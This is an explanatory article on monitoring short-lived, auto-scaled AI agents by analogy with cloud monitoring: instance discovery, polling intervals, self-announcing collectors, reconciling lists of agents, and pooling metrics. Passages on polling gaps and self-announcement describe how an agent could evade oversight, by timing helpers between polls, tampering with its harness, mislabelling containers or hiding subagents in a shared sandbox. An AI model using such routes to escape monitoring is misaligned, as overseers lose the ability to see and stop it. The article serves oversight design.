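# Monitoring short-lived AI agents on auto-scaled cloud resources

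## Cloud instances, AI agents and the comparison between them

An AI agent is a language model and the software that connects it to tools, so it can carry out tasks such as fixing a program or reading a large number of contracts. Companies run agents on computers rented from cloud providers, often starting many copies at once and shutting them down when the work is done. Whoever is responsible for the agents needs to know what each one did, on whose behalf, and how to stop it.

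Cloud engineers faced a similar problem in the 2010s. The machines behind a website began to appear and disappear within minutes, and the engineers still had to tell whether the website was healthy. They responded by monitoring the service as a whole instead of individual machines. Whether this approach works for AI agents depends on how much they have in common with cloud machines.

### Machines that last for minutes

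A virtual machine is a computer implemented in software. One physical server can run several, each a full machine with its own operating system, according to the documentation of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers. Containers share an operating system, so they start faster but are less isolated from each other. A cloud instance is one virtual machine or container that a customer rents or starts on demand, often for only a few minutes. The difference between the two types rarely matters for monitoring.

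Renting by the minute saves money because demand changes. A shop's website may need forty machines on a Friday evening and five at dawn, and an auto-scaler is the software that adds and removes them. *Auto-scaling Web Applications in Clouds* (Qu, Calheiros and Buyya, 2016) describes a continuous control loop in which the software measures the load, works out whether there are too few or too many machines, plans a change, and makes it through the cloud provider's interface. Launching more machines is called scaling out, and shutting some down is called scaling in. In the simplest commercial versions, the customer writes the rules beforehand, for instance that another machine should start whenever average processor use passes a threshold. The auto-scaler of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also checks the health of running instances and replaces the ones that fail, without the operator having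 to act. The rate at which instances appear and disappear is called churn.

A tier is a named part of an application that keeps its role while its machines change. A common arrangement has one tier for the pages that visitors see, another for the application's logic and a third for the database. Within a tier, a load balancer spreads incoming requests over the running machines, which works best when any machine can handle any request. Qu and colleagues give the example of someone who logs into a social network, looks at a timeline and posts an update. If the server stores the record of that visit, every later click has to go back to the same server, and the auto-scaler cannot shut it down until the visit ends. Engineers therefore usually move the record to the visitor's device or a shared cache before they turn on auto-scaling, so that machines can be removed without losing any visit records.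 Auto-scalers often leave the database tier alone, presumably because its data can't be moved out in the same way.

Monitoring tools were slow to adapt to short-lived cloud machines. In the basic design, a small program on each machine, the collector, sends metrics (numbers measured repeatedly over time, such as requests per second) to a central server. Cloud papers tend to call the collector a "monitoring agent", but it is unrelated to AI agents. *Monitoring Elastically Adaptive Multi-Cloud Services* (Trihinas, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2015) points out that administrators had traditionally used tools such as Nagios, Ganglia and Zabbix on fixed or slowly changing sets of machines, where a list edited by hand is good enough. On a cloud, a virtual machine might run for several minutes and then move to another server or shut down, and each change meant adjusting the monitoring again. With a list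 edited by hand, a new machine goes unmonitored until someone adds it, and a machine that is gone sets off an alarm because it no longer responds. Newer tools find the machines automatically.

Many cloud instances are too short-lived to track in a hand-kept list. *LAVA* (2024), a paper on placing virtual machines on servers, reports that 88 percent of virtual machines in one production cloud lived for less than an hour. Containers can be even shorter-lived. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* found that 60 percent of them live for a minute or less, though Sysdig sells container security and the data come from its own customers. Longer-lived machines nevertheless use most of the resources. In the *LAVA* data, machines that lasted an hour or more used 98 percent. *Coach* (2025), a study of how to pack virtual machines more tightly, has a different mix, with 28 percent of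 machines lasting over a day, but these also took about 96 percent of the processor time that customers had reserved. Short-lived machines therefore add little to the bill, but their number matters more when monitoring for misconduct, since a minute is long enough to delete a file.

### What an agent is made of

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs agents for customers as a hosted service. Its *Claude Managed Agents overview* defines an agent as a saved configuration consisting of a model, a system prompt (the standing instructions), tools, connections and packaged skills. A session is "a running agent instance" working on a specific task, and one configuration can be used for any number of sessions.

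A running session needs a harness, a loop of ordinary code that sends text to the model and gets back either an answer or a request to use a tool. When the model requests a tool, the harness passes the request on, adds the result to the text and sends the text to the model again. Commands and file edits run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that is typically a container or a virtual machine. The model works only from the text in its context window, and long tasks produce more text than fits. Harnesses deal with this by summarising old material or by having the model save notes to files. Anthropic's service also keeps a full log of the session outside the context window, and the harness can fetch earlier events from it.

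Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that originally kept the harness, log and sandbox in a single container. If the container failed, the whole session was lost, and engineers had to recover stuck containers. In cloud slang, the container was a "pet", a named machine that must not be lost, as opposed to "cattle", which are interchangeable. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container and stored the log separately from both. Now, when a container fails, the model receives an error message, as it would from any failed tool, and can request a new container. When a harness fails, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

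As a result, agent instances and cloud instances no longer correspond one to one. A session that never runs code needs no container, while others may use several, and agents can pass containers to each other. Sessions also no longer wait for a container at the start, which cut the median delay before the first output by roughly 60 percent.

A single sandbox can also hold many agent instances. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, an agent can hand work to subagents within its own session, and all of them share the same sandbox, files and stored credentials. Each has its own thread and conversation history. The agent can start copies of itself or define new kinds of agent as it runs. Up to 25 such subagent threads can exist at a time, and agents in the larger automated workflows do not count towards the limit. If an agent instance is one running copy with its own context window,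 one session can therefore hold 26 instances or more. A collector on that machine would report their combined processor use as one number.

A single agent can also span many short sessions. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes sixteen agents that wrote a compiler over two weeks. Each agent was a loop that started a new session in a fresh container whenever the previous one ended. The new session had no memory of earlier ones, so it used the progress files they had left to work out where things stood. The sixteen agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions in total, or about 125 each on average. One agent accidentally killed its own loop with a command it typed, so an agent can also disappear without anyone having decided to remove it.

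### A thousand agents at once

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) is the best public description of a large run. In that run, 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Two months earlier, Anthropic had taken 11 days to do the same job with dozens of agents, a purpose-built platform and a researcher giving directions.

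One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Martin and colleagues told the lead to split the problem up and assign the parts, told the helpers to expect work from the lead, and otherwise left the team to organise itself. Each agent had a sandbox on its own lightweight virtual machine, containing a shell, a file editor, the project's files and the Lean tools. The harness loop also ran inside the sandbox. The agents had separate machines because a single shared machine reached its limit at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk or processor capacity ran out.

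None of the sandboxes had internet access. Their only outside connection was a pipe to a gateway, which carried requests to the model, which ran elsewhere, and traffic to two shared stores (places that several agent instances can read and write). These were a Git repository for the proof files and a Postgres database, which the agents used to claim tasks, leave notes for one another and log finished work. An overseer monitoring the gateway would therefore have seen all outside traffic from the thousand machines.

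Running one agent per machine is about as simple as such layouts get. Martin and colleagues also chose the team's size and assigned the roles themselves, so the run is better evidence of scale than of churn. Carlini's smaller project is the better example of churn.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) describes an effort with more agents, which settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The successful group had roughly 10,000 agents running at once, and the solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other. Partway through, it moved agents over from other problems and switched them to a further trained version of the model when one became available.

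### What an overseer wants to know

At this scale, no overseer can monitor the agents just by watching them, whether that overseer is the engineer on duty, the company that deployed the agents or an outside auditor. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that real-time human oversight is hard when agents and their subagents interact at superhuman speed, and that kill switches and rollbacks might not be effective against them. Oversight also costs money and reduces the autonomy that people deploy agents for.

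Two lists of requirements suggest what overseers would need. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025), a proposal for companies that run agents commercially, starts from the need to send accurate invoices. It calls for identity records that include an owner and permissions, a history of tasks with times and durations, and the power to activate, pause or terminate an agent in real time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) focuses more on reconstructing failures. Its foundational controls include a log of the whole chain of execution, including handoffs between agents, and identifiers that distinguish between otherwise identical instances. It also calls for each identity to be linked to a principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts.

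Put together, the lists come down to five questions:

- What is running now? The answer has to go down to single agent instances, because a fault in one of 999 identical helpers is not a fault in all of them.
- For whom is it running? An instance that another agent started still acts for some principal, perhaps several steps away.
- What did it do? Here the overseer needs actions and their order, and processor readings will not supply them.
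- What did it start? The record of which instance started which others is the lineage. The NANDA proposal's list has no item for it, whereas a log of the full execution chain would contain it.
- Can someone stop it, and will that also stop whatever it started?

### The comparison and its four premises

Cloud monitoring solved the problem of following something stable whose parts keep changing, though it served other purposes. Trihinas and colleagues list these as deciding how to allocate resources, catching security breaches and network problems, and verifying that a service keeps to its contract. The obvious way to apply the solution to AI agents is by analogy, with a logical agent corresponding to a tier and its instances to the tier's machines. A logical agent is whatever an overseer treats as the same agent across several instances. In Carlini's project, it could be one of the sixteen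 loops, with its roughly 125 sessions as the instances. What counts as one agent is disputed. *How to Count AIs* (2026) opens with an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself and may be one agent or seventeen.

Among agent developers, Anthropic comes closest to making the comparison when it applies the pets-and-cattle analogy to its own service. Its fix stores what is worth keeping outside the disposable machine, much as web engineers did with the record of a visit. However, Anthropic treats only containers and harnesses as cattle, and it preserves the session. Treating whole sessions as interchangeable members of a larger group goes further than Anthropic does and is an inference from cloud practice.

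The inference needs four premises. Each describes an ordinary web tier well enough, and each has a counterpart for agents.

1. Someone declares the logical unit in advance. An operator names the web tier and sets its rules before the first machine starts, so there is never any doubt about what a given machine belongs to. With agents, someone would have to settle before the run which instances will count as one agent.

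2. The overseer can know the unit's current members. An auto-scaler starts and stops the machines in its group, so a membership list exists somewhere even if it changes by the minute. The counterpart is a complete list of the agent instances running at a given moment, including those that other agents started.

3. Members are interchangeable, so the overseer can pool their readings. Since any machine can serve any visitor, the average response time of forty machines describes the tier, and it rarely matters which of them was slow. For agents this would mean that a figure taken over all the instances tells the overseer what any one of them is like.

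4. A member stops mattering once it is gone. The departed web server held no visitor's data, another has taken its place, and in the *LAVA* figures the machines that lived for less than an hour accounted for only 2 percent of resources anyway. An overseer of agents who relied on this premise could close the file on an instance when it shuts down.

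## How a monitor knows which machines or agents are running

The first two premises concern which units exist and which machines or agent instances currently belong to each. Cloud monitoring tools record the two separately. A map shows how a service is divided into tiers, and it changes only when engineers redesign the service. The list of running machines can change every minute, and the tools differ mainly in how they keep it current.

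### The map from a service to its machines

In *MELA* (2013), Moldovan, Copil and colleagues describe a map with four levels. The top level is the cloud service, meaning the whole application. It divides into service topologies, which are groups of parts that work closely together, and each topology divides into service units, the individual parts. The lowest level is the virtual machines that run the units. A tier is roughly a service unit, though engineers also use the word for a whole topology.

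Their example is a service that receives and stores sensor data. One topology, Event Processing, contains a load balancer and the servers that process requests. The other, Data End, contains the nodes that store the data and a controller that manages them. The service needs more machines as more sensors connect, so the researchers chose a load balancer and a database that accept new machines without a restart.

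The written version of the map is a ten-line XML file. It gives names and identifiers for one service, two topologies and four units, but lists no machines, so it stays correct even after an auto-scaler replaces all of them. MELA links this file to a separate run-time view that shows the machines. An operator who finds that the service costs too much per client can look one level down for the reason, which might be overloaded event-processing servers or a slow connection between them and the data controller. MELA also combines the machines' readings into figures for each level, using rules that the operator writes.

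MELA doesn't create the map or find the machines. According to Moldovan and colleagues, users can write the map themselves or have another tool extract it. In the experiments, MELA took its readings from Ganglia, an older monitoring tool.

### Declared tiers and inferred tiers

*System And Method Of Adaptively And Dynamically Modelling And Monitoring Applications* (Katz, Eaton and colleagues, 2015) is a patent application from Stackdriver, a cloud monitoring company. It describes a way to work out the tiers automatically, starting from metadata, the information that a cloud provider holds about each machine.

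Machines with similar names, such as Mongo-1, Mongo-2 and Mongo-3, probably do the same job. So do machines that share a set of firewall rules or sit behind the same load balancer. Open network ports can reveal what software is running. For example, web traffic typically uses port 80. The monitoring software can also send a test message to a port and examine the reply, or look at the requests a machine sends. Katz and colleagues suggest treating the whole task as a clustering problem, in which an algorithm groups machines with similar metadata.

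They distinguish ordinary groups from clusters, whose members should all behave alike. All the machines in live use might form a group, even though they do many different jobs. A set of ad servers is more likely to be a cluster, and if one of them behaves differently from the rest, the software can alert the customer. The software can also group machines into a cluster because their memory, disk and network use look similar. That is riskier for oversight, because a machine that starts to misbehave could drop out of the cluster, and the software would then have nothing to compare it with.

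Customers can declare their own groups to improve on the software's guesses. It is hard to say how often the guesses are right because the source is a patent application, which describes a design and is weak evidence of how well it works.

Kubernetes relies on users to declare which group a pod belongs to. Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors* explains that users attach labels, which are short key-value pairs such as "tier: frontend", to objects such as pods (one or more containers that run together). Labels need not be unique, and many pods normally carry the same one. A selector is a query over labels, so selecting "environment=production" and "tier=frontend" returns the front-end pods in production at that moment. A new pod with the right label therefore belongs to the tier as soon as it exists. Kubernetes also uses selectors to decide which pods receive a service's traffic.

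In the documentation's example, a guestbook application has three front-end pods and a database with one master and two replicas. The pod names end in random characters, as in guestbook-fe-4nlpb, so a list of names would soon be out of date. A query for the guestbook's replicas returns those that exist when it runs.

Kubernetes attaches no meaning to the labels, so a pod labeled "frontend" could be running anything. Users can also change labels at any time, on a whole set of running pods with one command. Someone might forget to label a pod, but an operator can find pods without a tier label by using a selector for objects that lack a given key.

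Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, collects metrics by contacting each of its targets at regular intervals, a process called scraping. According to its documentation, a scrape configuration specifies a set of targets and how to scrape them. Packt's *Running Prometheus on Kubernetes* describes listing targets by hand as tedious in larger setups and "completely pointless" once auto-scaling is on. Prometheus can instead load its targets from Kubernetes, and it adds new pods automatically when a deployment grows. Grafana Labs' *discovery.kubernetes* does the same for that company's collector.

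Both tools can use a watch, an open connection over which Kubernetes sends each change as it happens. But watches put load on Kubernetes. According to the Prometheus template for Pkl, a configuration language, every combination of selectors adds another list request and watch, though selectors are still recommended for monitoring a few pods in a large cluster. Grafana Labs warns that when every machine runs its own collector, each collector watches the entire cluster by default, and a managed Kubernetes service may start to throttle the requests.

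Kubernetes is close to the ideal case for the first two premises because the label identifies the tier, and the same software starts the pods and reports which ones exist.

### Collectors that announce themselves

JCatascopia, the monitoring system that Trihinas and colleagues presented in 2015, gets its list without any help from the platform. Its collectors contact the monitoring server themselves. In the usual publish-and-subscribe arrangement, the receiver of data looks up each sender in a directory and subscribes to it. On a cloud, the senders are the part that keeps changing while the monitoring servers mostly stay where they are, so Trihinas and colleagues had the senders start the exchange:

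1. A new machine starts with a collector on it. The collector contacts any monitoring server, which redirects it to a "seed" server. The seed replies with the server or servers that the collector should use, which might be the nearest or the least busy.
2. The collector sends those servers a SUBSCRIBE message to say that it exists.
3. It follows this with a METADATA message containing its identifier and the metrics it will report.
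4. It starts sending the metrics.
5. When the machine shuts down, the collector sends a TERM message, and the server takes it off the list.

Servers do not need to know addresses beforehand, and nobody has to restart the monitoring when a machine joins. If a machine's network address changes, its collector sends a new METADATA message. Requests to the old address fail until that message arrives.

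The TERM message comes from a shutdown hook, code that Java runs when a program ends in an orderly way. The hook doesn't run when the physical server loses power or the operating system kills the program by force, though Trihinas and colleagues write as if it always runs. The message also can't arrive if the network is down. Sudden shutdowns may be common, because an auto-scaler removes machines when that suits the main application, whether or not the monitoring software has finished.

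The earlier version of the system, *JCatascopia* (Trihinas, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2014), detects departures by checking whether collectors have stopped sending messages. The server checks its collectors at regular intervals and marks each one DOWN after the check. A collector clears the mark by sending new metrics or, if it has none, a short heartbeat message. If it stays DOWN for a set number of checks in a row, the server marks it DEAD and disconnects it. The operator chooses both the interval and the number of checks. With a check every 10 seconds and a limit of three misses, a machine that dies just after sending a reading can stay on the list for up to 40 seconds, which is twice the lifetime of a container that ran for 20 seconds.

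A collector may also go silent because the network has failed, even though its machine is fine. If the collector sends data after the 2015 version has dropped its connection, the server replies with RECONNECT, and the collector can authenticate and rejoin. Trihinas and colleagues say that other monitoring systems mark such late data as malicious and ignore it, while the collector keeps sending with no sign of a problem. The cloud provider's records could help show what happened. The metadata that Katz and colleagues describe can include whether a machine has terminated and whether the customer or the provider ended it, for example after a crash.

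The list also has to survive the loss of the server that holds it. JCatascopia's servers regularly share which collectors each is responsible for, so that the others can take over if one fails. In a test with 120 virtual machines and five monitoring servers, Trihinas and colleagues cut off one server, then two, and so on. The collectors moved to the remaining servers automatically, and the recovery time grew linearly with the number of servers cut off.

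A machine on the list still has to be assigned to a tier, such as the database, before it counts towards that tier's average. In one of the 2014 experiments, Trihinas and colleagues expanded a database from two machines to twelve. Each time they added a machine, they sent its identifier to the monitoring server in a separate request. Without that request, the server would have received the machine's readings but left them out of the database's average.

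### Other ways to keep the list current

*Monitoring Virtual Networks with Lattice* (Clayman, Galis and Mamatas, 2010) describes Lattice, a monitoring system that gets its list of running virtual machines from the hypervisor, the software that runs them on a physical server. A controller regularly retrieves this list and compares it with the previous one. It adds a probe, a small program that takes readings, for each new machine and deletes the probe for each missing one. Lattice gives each virtual machine its own probe, although one per hypervisor would have been simpler. With a shared probe, every message would have contained readings for all the virtual machines on the server, and the monitoring software would have had to treat virtual machines differently from physical ones.

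A machine appears on this list even if it doesn't announce itself, and one that stops suddenly is gone from the list at the next comparison. The readings were less dependable. The library that Clayman and colleagues used to query the hypervisor reported zero network traffic for every virtual machine, so they measured traffic on the physical server instead. The library could also handle only one request at a time, and simultaneous requests sometimes crashed the whole system.

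Trihinas and colleagues object that Lattice depends on one hypervisor, Xen, although Clayman and colleagues chose their library because it works with several. The larger drawback is that the method requires access to the hypervisor, which someone renting machines from a public cloud does not normally have. Such a customer can instead request a list of machines through the provider's programming interface, as the Stackdriver design does.

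*Panoptes* (Uriarte and Becker Westphall, 2014), designed for private clouds, uses a broker as a central contact point. A private cloud is one that a single organisation runs for itself. Trihinas and colleagues say that a new collector asks the broker for the available monitoring servers, notifies all of them, and waits for them to subscribe. They consider this too much overhead when machines come and go quickly, though they were promoting a competing system, JCatascopia. When a Panoptes collector leaves, it has to notify the broker and every monitoring server. A JCatascopia collector notifies only the servers it reports to, usually a small fraction of the total.

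*Self Managing Monitoring for Highly Elastic Large Scale Cloud Deployments* (Ward and Barker, 2014) describes Varanus, a monitoring system with no central server. Each machine passes readings to a few others, which pass them on in turn, a technique called gossip. A new machine gets a list of groups from an existing member, compares itself with each group, and joins the most similar one. Location counts most, followed by the main software on the machine, the information it received at startup, and any supporting software. Varanus infers its groups, as Stackdriver's software does, but each machine works out its own place. Machines in the same group share full readings almost constantly, while different groups exchange summaries and a few contact addresses.

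Ward and Barker tested Varanus on 200 virtual machines in Amazon's cloud against three designs that are more conventional. In a flat pull design, one server polls every machine. In a hierarchical pull design, servers between the central one and the machines do the polling. In a push design, machines send their readings to one of several servers, which forward them to a central one. The tests used patterns of churn that the researchers had obtained by running an auto-scaled web application under different loads.

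| Design | Delay at the peak of random churn | Lowest processor use | Highest processor use, exponential churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pull | about 30 seconds | 5% | 9% |
| Hierarchical pull | about 30 seconds | 6% | 14% |
| Push | about 8 seconds | 4% | 11% |
| Varanus | 6 seconds (usually about 4) | about 6% | 8% |

The delay is how long a reading takes to reach someone outside the system, and processor use is monitoring's share of the total across all machines. The pull designs did badly because the server has to work out a new polling schedule whenever machines join, while still polling the others. With a delay of 30 seconds, a container that runs for 20 seconds is gone before anyone sees its first reading.

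Varanus is steadier than the other designs, but it doesn't always use fewer resources. When little is changing, it uses about 6 percent of processor capacity, compared with 4 percent for the push design. Machines also take 8 percent longer on average to join Varanus because they have to find their group first. Ward and Barker wrote all four programs, which makes the comparison between designs fairer but less informative about real products such as Nagios. The tests measured the delay before readings arrived, but they don't show how many short-lived machines each design missed altogether.

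### What polling misses

A monitor that asks for the list at intervals can miss a machine that starts and ends between two requests. Suppose that an instance lives for L seconds and the monitor polls every T seconds, and that the timing of the two is unrelated. If L is at least T, some poll must fall within the instance's life. If L is less than T, the monitor sees the instance only if the next poll comes within L seconds of its start. The wait for the next poll is equally likely to be anything between 0 and T, so the chance of this is L/T. In general:

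P(seen) = min(1, L/T)

Katz and colleagues suggest asking the provider for an update every five minutes. An instance that lives for 40 seconds then has a 13 percent chance (40/300 seconds) of appearing in an update. They also note that the number of machines a customer runs can change by hundreds in a day. Most of those machines presumably run for hours, so a five-minute interval is often short enough for them.

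Polling every five minutes is much too slow for containers. In Sysdig's data, 60 percent of containers live for a minute or less, and each of these has at most a 20 percent chance of appearing in a poll. The polls would therefore miss at least 48 percent of all containers.

Detection also depends heavily on when instances start. If 1,000 instances each live for 40 seconds and start at unrelated times, the monitor will detect about 133 of them, which may be enough to show that something is going on. If they all start together, it has a 13 percent chance of detecting all 1,000 and otherwise detects none. AI agents often start in batches, so the second case is more relevant.

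Polling every 40 seconds would catch every instance in this example, but it would require more requests. The provider could also keep finished machines on the list for a while. If a machine stays there for R seconds after it ends, the probability that a poll finds it becomes min(1, (L + R)/T), so with R at 260 seconds, a five-minute poll catches every 40-second instance. Stackdriver's design includes a "terminated" status in its metadata, which would allow this. The overseer would learn that the machine had existed, but too late to take any readings from it.

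The formula no longer applies if an AI agent can choose when the instance starts and ends. An agent that knew the polling schedule could start a helper just after one poll and end it before the next, so polling would never detect it. A Kubernetes watch would detect the helper if it ran as a pod and the watch stayed connected, because every pod start produces a message.

### Listing AI agents

These methods were built for machines, but they also work well for some AI agents. Kubernetes could have listed the containers in Carlini's compiler project as they started and stopped, and a label on each container could have recorded which of the sixteen loops it belonged to. In the Fermat run, each agent had its own virtual machine, so the provider's list of machines would have matched the list of agents.

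Machines and agents do not correspond when subagents share a sandbox, as they do in Anthropic's hosted service, or when a session has no sandbox. In these cases, the platform's list accurately shows which machines are running but does not reliably show which agents are.

Even with one agent per machine, the platform doesn't show what the agent is doing. Katz and colleagues note that a provider's interface gives a machine's type, location and capacity, but information about what is running inside is available only from inside. For a web server, that information is the name of a program, but for an AI agent it would also have to include the task, which can change while the program stays the same. Stackdriver's inference would probably have put the helpers' machines in the Fermat run into one group, since they had the same tools and network restrictions. That grouping would be correct, but it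 wouldn't show which helper was working on which part of the proof.

Self-announcement could supply information the platform lacks. A harness could send a message like SUBSCRIBE for every agent instance it starts, including subagents, with METADATA giving the task, the principal and the instance that requested the start. The harness would send TERM when the instance finished. Trihinas and colleagues designed their protocol for machines, so using it to track agents is an extension of their idea, though a fairly direct one.

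The extension assumes that the software making the announcement is honest and correctly configured. Cloud engineers rarely have to think about this because web servers don't normally interfere with their own monitoring. An AI agent with access to a command line may be able to stop or alter a harness that runs in the same sandbox, on purpose or by mistake. A forced kill, like the accidental one in Carlini's project, would leave no chance to send TERM. Missing heartbeats would eventually reveal the loss of an agent that had announced itself, but a monitor that relied on them would not detect an agent that had never done so.

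In a web tier, the monitor can simply compare the announcements with the auto-scaler's record of how many machines it started. If forty machines are running and only thirty-nine collectors have reported, one is missing. When an agent can start subagents as it runs, nobody sets the number in advance, so the monitor has no expected total unless a service outside the agent's control has to approve each start.

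A label that names a container's principal is also only as reliable as whoever writes it. That is a person or a deployment system if one of them starts every container, but agents with permission to start containers may be writing the labels themselves. Gossip would be a poor choice where an overseer distrusts the agents, because each member's information reaches the overseer through other members.

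A monitor could also build its list of running agents from their requests to the model. An agent instance has to call a model to do anything, and if the model runs elsewhere, those calls pass through a gateway that can log them. The log would include even an agent that ran for ten seconds, which polling could miss. It would not directly give the number of instances, because several can use the same credentials, and it would omit any agent whose model runs on its own machine.

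### Comparing several lists

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that companies often don't know which agents they have. Both work for Aurite AI, which develops control software for agents. New employees go through a hiring process, and someone sets up each new service, but anyone who can call an API can create an agent. A control system that covers only the agents someone has registered with it therefore "governs the compliant subset" and misses the agents to worry about.

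They argue that other controls cannot make up for a missing list of running agents. An identity check applies only to agents that present themselves, a policy engine rules only on actions that agents ask to take, and a log records only what happened when an agent made contact. All three miss an agent that never makes contact, and uncontrolled agents are the least likely to make contact.

Oswal and Cadeddu propose gathering evidence of agents from several sources and comparing it. Source code may contain instructions for creating an agent, and deployment records may show one running. The system that issues credentials, which running programs use to prove their identity, may have issued some to an agent. Oswal and Cadeddu expect these sources to differ and treat the differences as the useful result, because anything that appears in one source but not another may be an unlisted agent.

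They discuss two kinds of mismatch. An agent that exists in code but hasn't been deployed is harmless for now, while a running program that holds a credential but matches no known code is much more serious. The table also includes the other combinations, with interpretations inferred from the same reasoning.

| In the code? | In the deployments? | Has a credential? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
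| Yes | No | No | Someone wrote an agent and never ran it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent may be using an employee's credential |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent has stopped, or runs somewhere the company does not scan, such as a laptop |
| No | Yes | Yes | Another company built the agent, or someone is running it without permission |
| No | Yes | No | The program is unknown and may not be an agent |
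| No | No | Yes | The credential is left over or stolen, or an unknown agent is using it |

The second row matters because an agent may use a person's credential. Oswal and Cadeddu say that every later log then shows the agent's actions as that person's. Such an agent would be missing from the list of credentials issued to agents, but comparing that list with the deployment records could reveal it.

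Churn would produce false alarms. The credentials Oswal and Cadeddu describe expire within minutes, which is short by ordinary standards but can outlast an agent instance. If an instance runs for 40 seconds and its credential lasts five minutes, the credential stays valid for 260 seconds after the instance stops. Someone comparing snapshots of the two lists during that time would see a mismatch like the one in the last row. Comparing everything that ran during an hour with every credential issued in that hour would avoid most of these cases, provided the deployment record comes from a feed of events. A record built by polling would have the gaps calculated above.

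The entries also have to refer to the same thing. Source code describes a kind of agent, while a deployment record may list thousands of containers running it. The simplest way to match them would be to put an identifier from the code into both the container's label and its credential. Without one, matching has to rely on names and similar clues, with the same risk of wrong guesses as in Stackdriver's design.

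The proposal is still largely untested. Oswal and Cadeddu have written and tested a library that scans code for agents, but their running system does not use it. The running system detects unfamiliar actions by refusing any action that nobody has defined and recording the attempt, so that an operator can decide whether to allow it in future. It keeps one entry per type of action for each organisation, because agents tend to retry after a refusal and could otherwise fill the database. These records show a company what its connected agents are trying to do, but they do not reveal agents that have never connected.

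An empty result from a scanner for unlisted agents would need checking too. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their own components, which was supposed to verify records, verified nothing for fifty days and still reported that it was ready. The scanner could fail in the same way, and its false report of zero would look the same as a true one. An operator could test for this by deploying a harmless agent, deliberately leaving it off one of the lists, and seeing whether the scanner finds it.

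Subagents are harder to detect because all three sources can miss them. If an agent in Anthropic's service defines a new kind of subagent during a session, the definition may never appear in the company's source code. The subagent also shares the agent's sandbox and credentials, so there is no new deployment or credential to find. The three lists therefore agree, and the only record of the subagent is in the session that started it.

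## Combining readings from many instances

An operator with a complete list of running machines knows what to monitor but not whether anything is wrong. Forty machines that each report thirty numbers every few seconds produce more readings than anyone can look at, so cloud tools combine them into a few figures for each tier. Combining readings from AI agents in this way relies on the third premise, that members are interchangeable, so a combined figure describes any one of them.

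### Why an auto-scaler looks at the tier

A reading from one machine is a poor guide to whether an auto-scaler should add or remove machines. Processor use on a single web server may jump because of one demanding request, which an extra machine would not speed up. If average use across the whole tier is high, the load balancer has little spare capacity to send work to, so an extra machine will help.

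JCatascopia, which Trihinas and colleagues built, combines readings from many instances using rules with three parts. Filter defines a new metric in terms of the ones collectors already report. Members lists the identifiers of the collectors to include, and Action sets when the server should notify the auto-scaler.

In the database example, the Filter is AVG(readps + writeps). The server adds each machine's reads and writes per second, then averages the sums across machines. The Action sends a message when the average drops below 25 percent or reaches 75 percent, presumably of what the machines can handle. An average suits the auto-scaler better than a total because the thresholds can stay the same as the tier grows. A total of 6,000 operations a second may be too much for two machines and very little for twelve.

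Each tier can have its own metric. In a test with a video service, the rule for the application servers was based on the average number of busy threads (roughly, requests in progress), with thresholds of 70 and 140. The database rule was based on average processor use, with thresholds of 30 and 85 percent.

Because a rule names individual machines, its member list must be updated whenever the tier scales. Suppose three machines are carrying 80 requests each, and the auto-scaler adds two more, so that all five now carry 48 each. If the list still names only the original three, the total comes out as 144 instead of 240. The average is still correct, but an average over an out-of-date list is reliable only if the machines are interchangeable, so that those listed are a fair sample of the whole tier.

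### Building figures level by level

MELA, the system with the four-level map, works from the bottom of the map upwards. It processes everything beneath an element, then applies the operator's rules to the results. Moldovan and colleagues give one such rule, for the hourly cost of data per client. It adds the outgoing data rates of the service units in a topology, divides the sum by the topology's number of clients, and stores the result in dollars as dataCostPerClient.

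The printed rule contains no price, so it gives an amount of data per client, which someone would still have to multiply by the provider's price. The rule also seems to have the wrong target, because the text says the figure is for the Data End topology but the rule uses the identifier for Event Processing. These are small slips in an example, but the software would still have produced a plausible number.

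The experiments used a simpler cost rule. MELA multiplied the number of machines in each topology by an hourly price, added up the topologies, and divided by the number of clients. Moldovan and colleagues imagined a provider that charges each client $2.50 a month, or about $0.0034 an hour, and found that the cost per client stayed below this charge in only about 76 percent of the situations MELA recorded. At the level below, Event Processing had too few clients to cover its costs in about 35 percent of situations, and in most of these its response times were high, which suggested a bottleneck rather than a lack of demand. Although the clients were simulated sensors, the example shows why a monitoring system should keep the readings that go into a pooled figure, at least for a while.

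Leitner, Inzinger and colleagues, in *Application-Level Performance Monitoring of Cloud Services*, argue that processor use is the wrong thing to pool, because a customer who orders a report cares how long it takes, and that is hard to work out from processor readings. In their design, programs send out an event when something of interest happens, and software combines the events for each machine, then for each pool of machines, then for the whole application. Their example is a company that analyses opinions on social networks. One pool counts the tweets it processes each second, another counts Facebook updates, and the application adds the two counts. A sample scaling rule adds a machine when the average time per item exceeds 2 milliseconds.

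Combining events before sending them to a central process saves capacity there. In one test without this step, twelve machines sent every event to the central process, and the network link was full at about 14,000 events a second.

### Sums, averages and percentiles

Totals are the easiest figures to combine. If each web server reports how many errors it returned today, the sum is the tier's total, whether the software adds all the counts at once or first adds them up within each data centre. Maximums work the same way, since the largest of several maximums is the largest value overall.

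Averages need weights. Suppose that one machine served 9,000 requests in 100 milliseconds on average and another served 1,000 in 500 milliseconds. The plain average of the two figures is 300 milliseconds, but the average request took 140. For machines with n requests each and average times m, the correct formula is:

mean = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Prometheus records the number of observations and their sum, so an operator can calculate the average for any group of machines.

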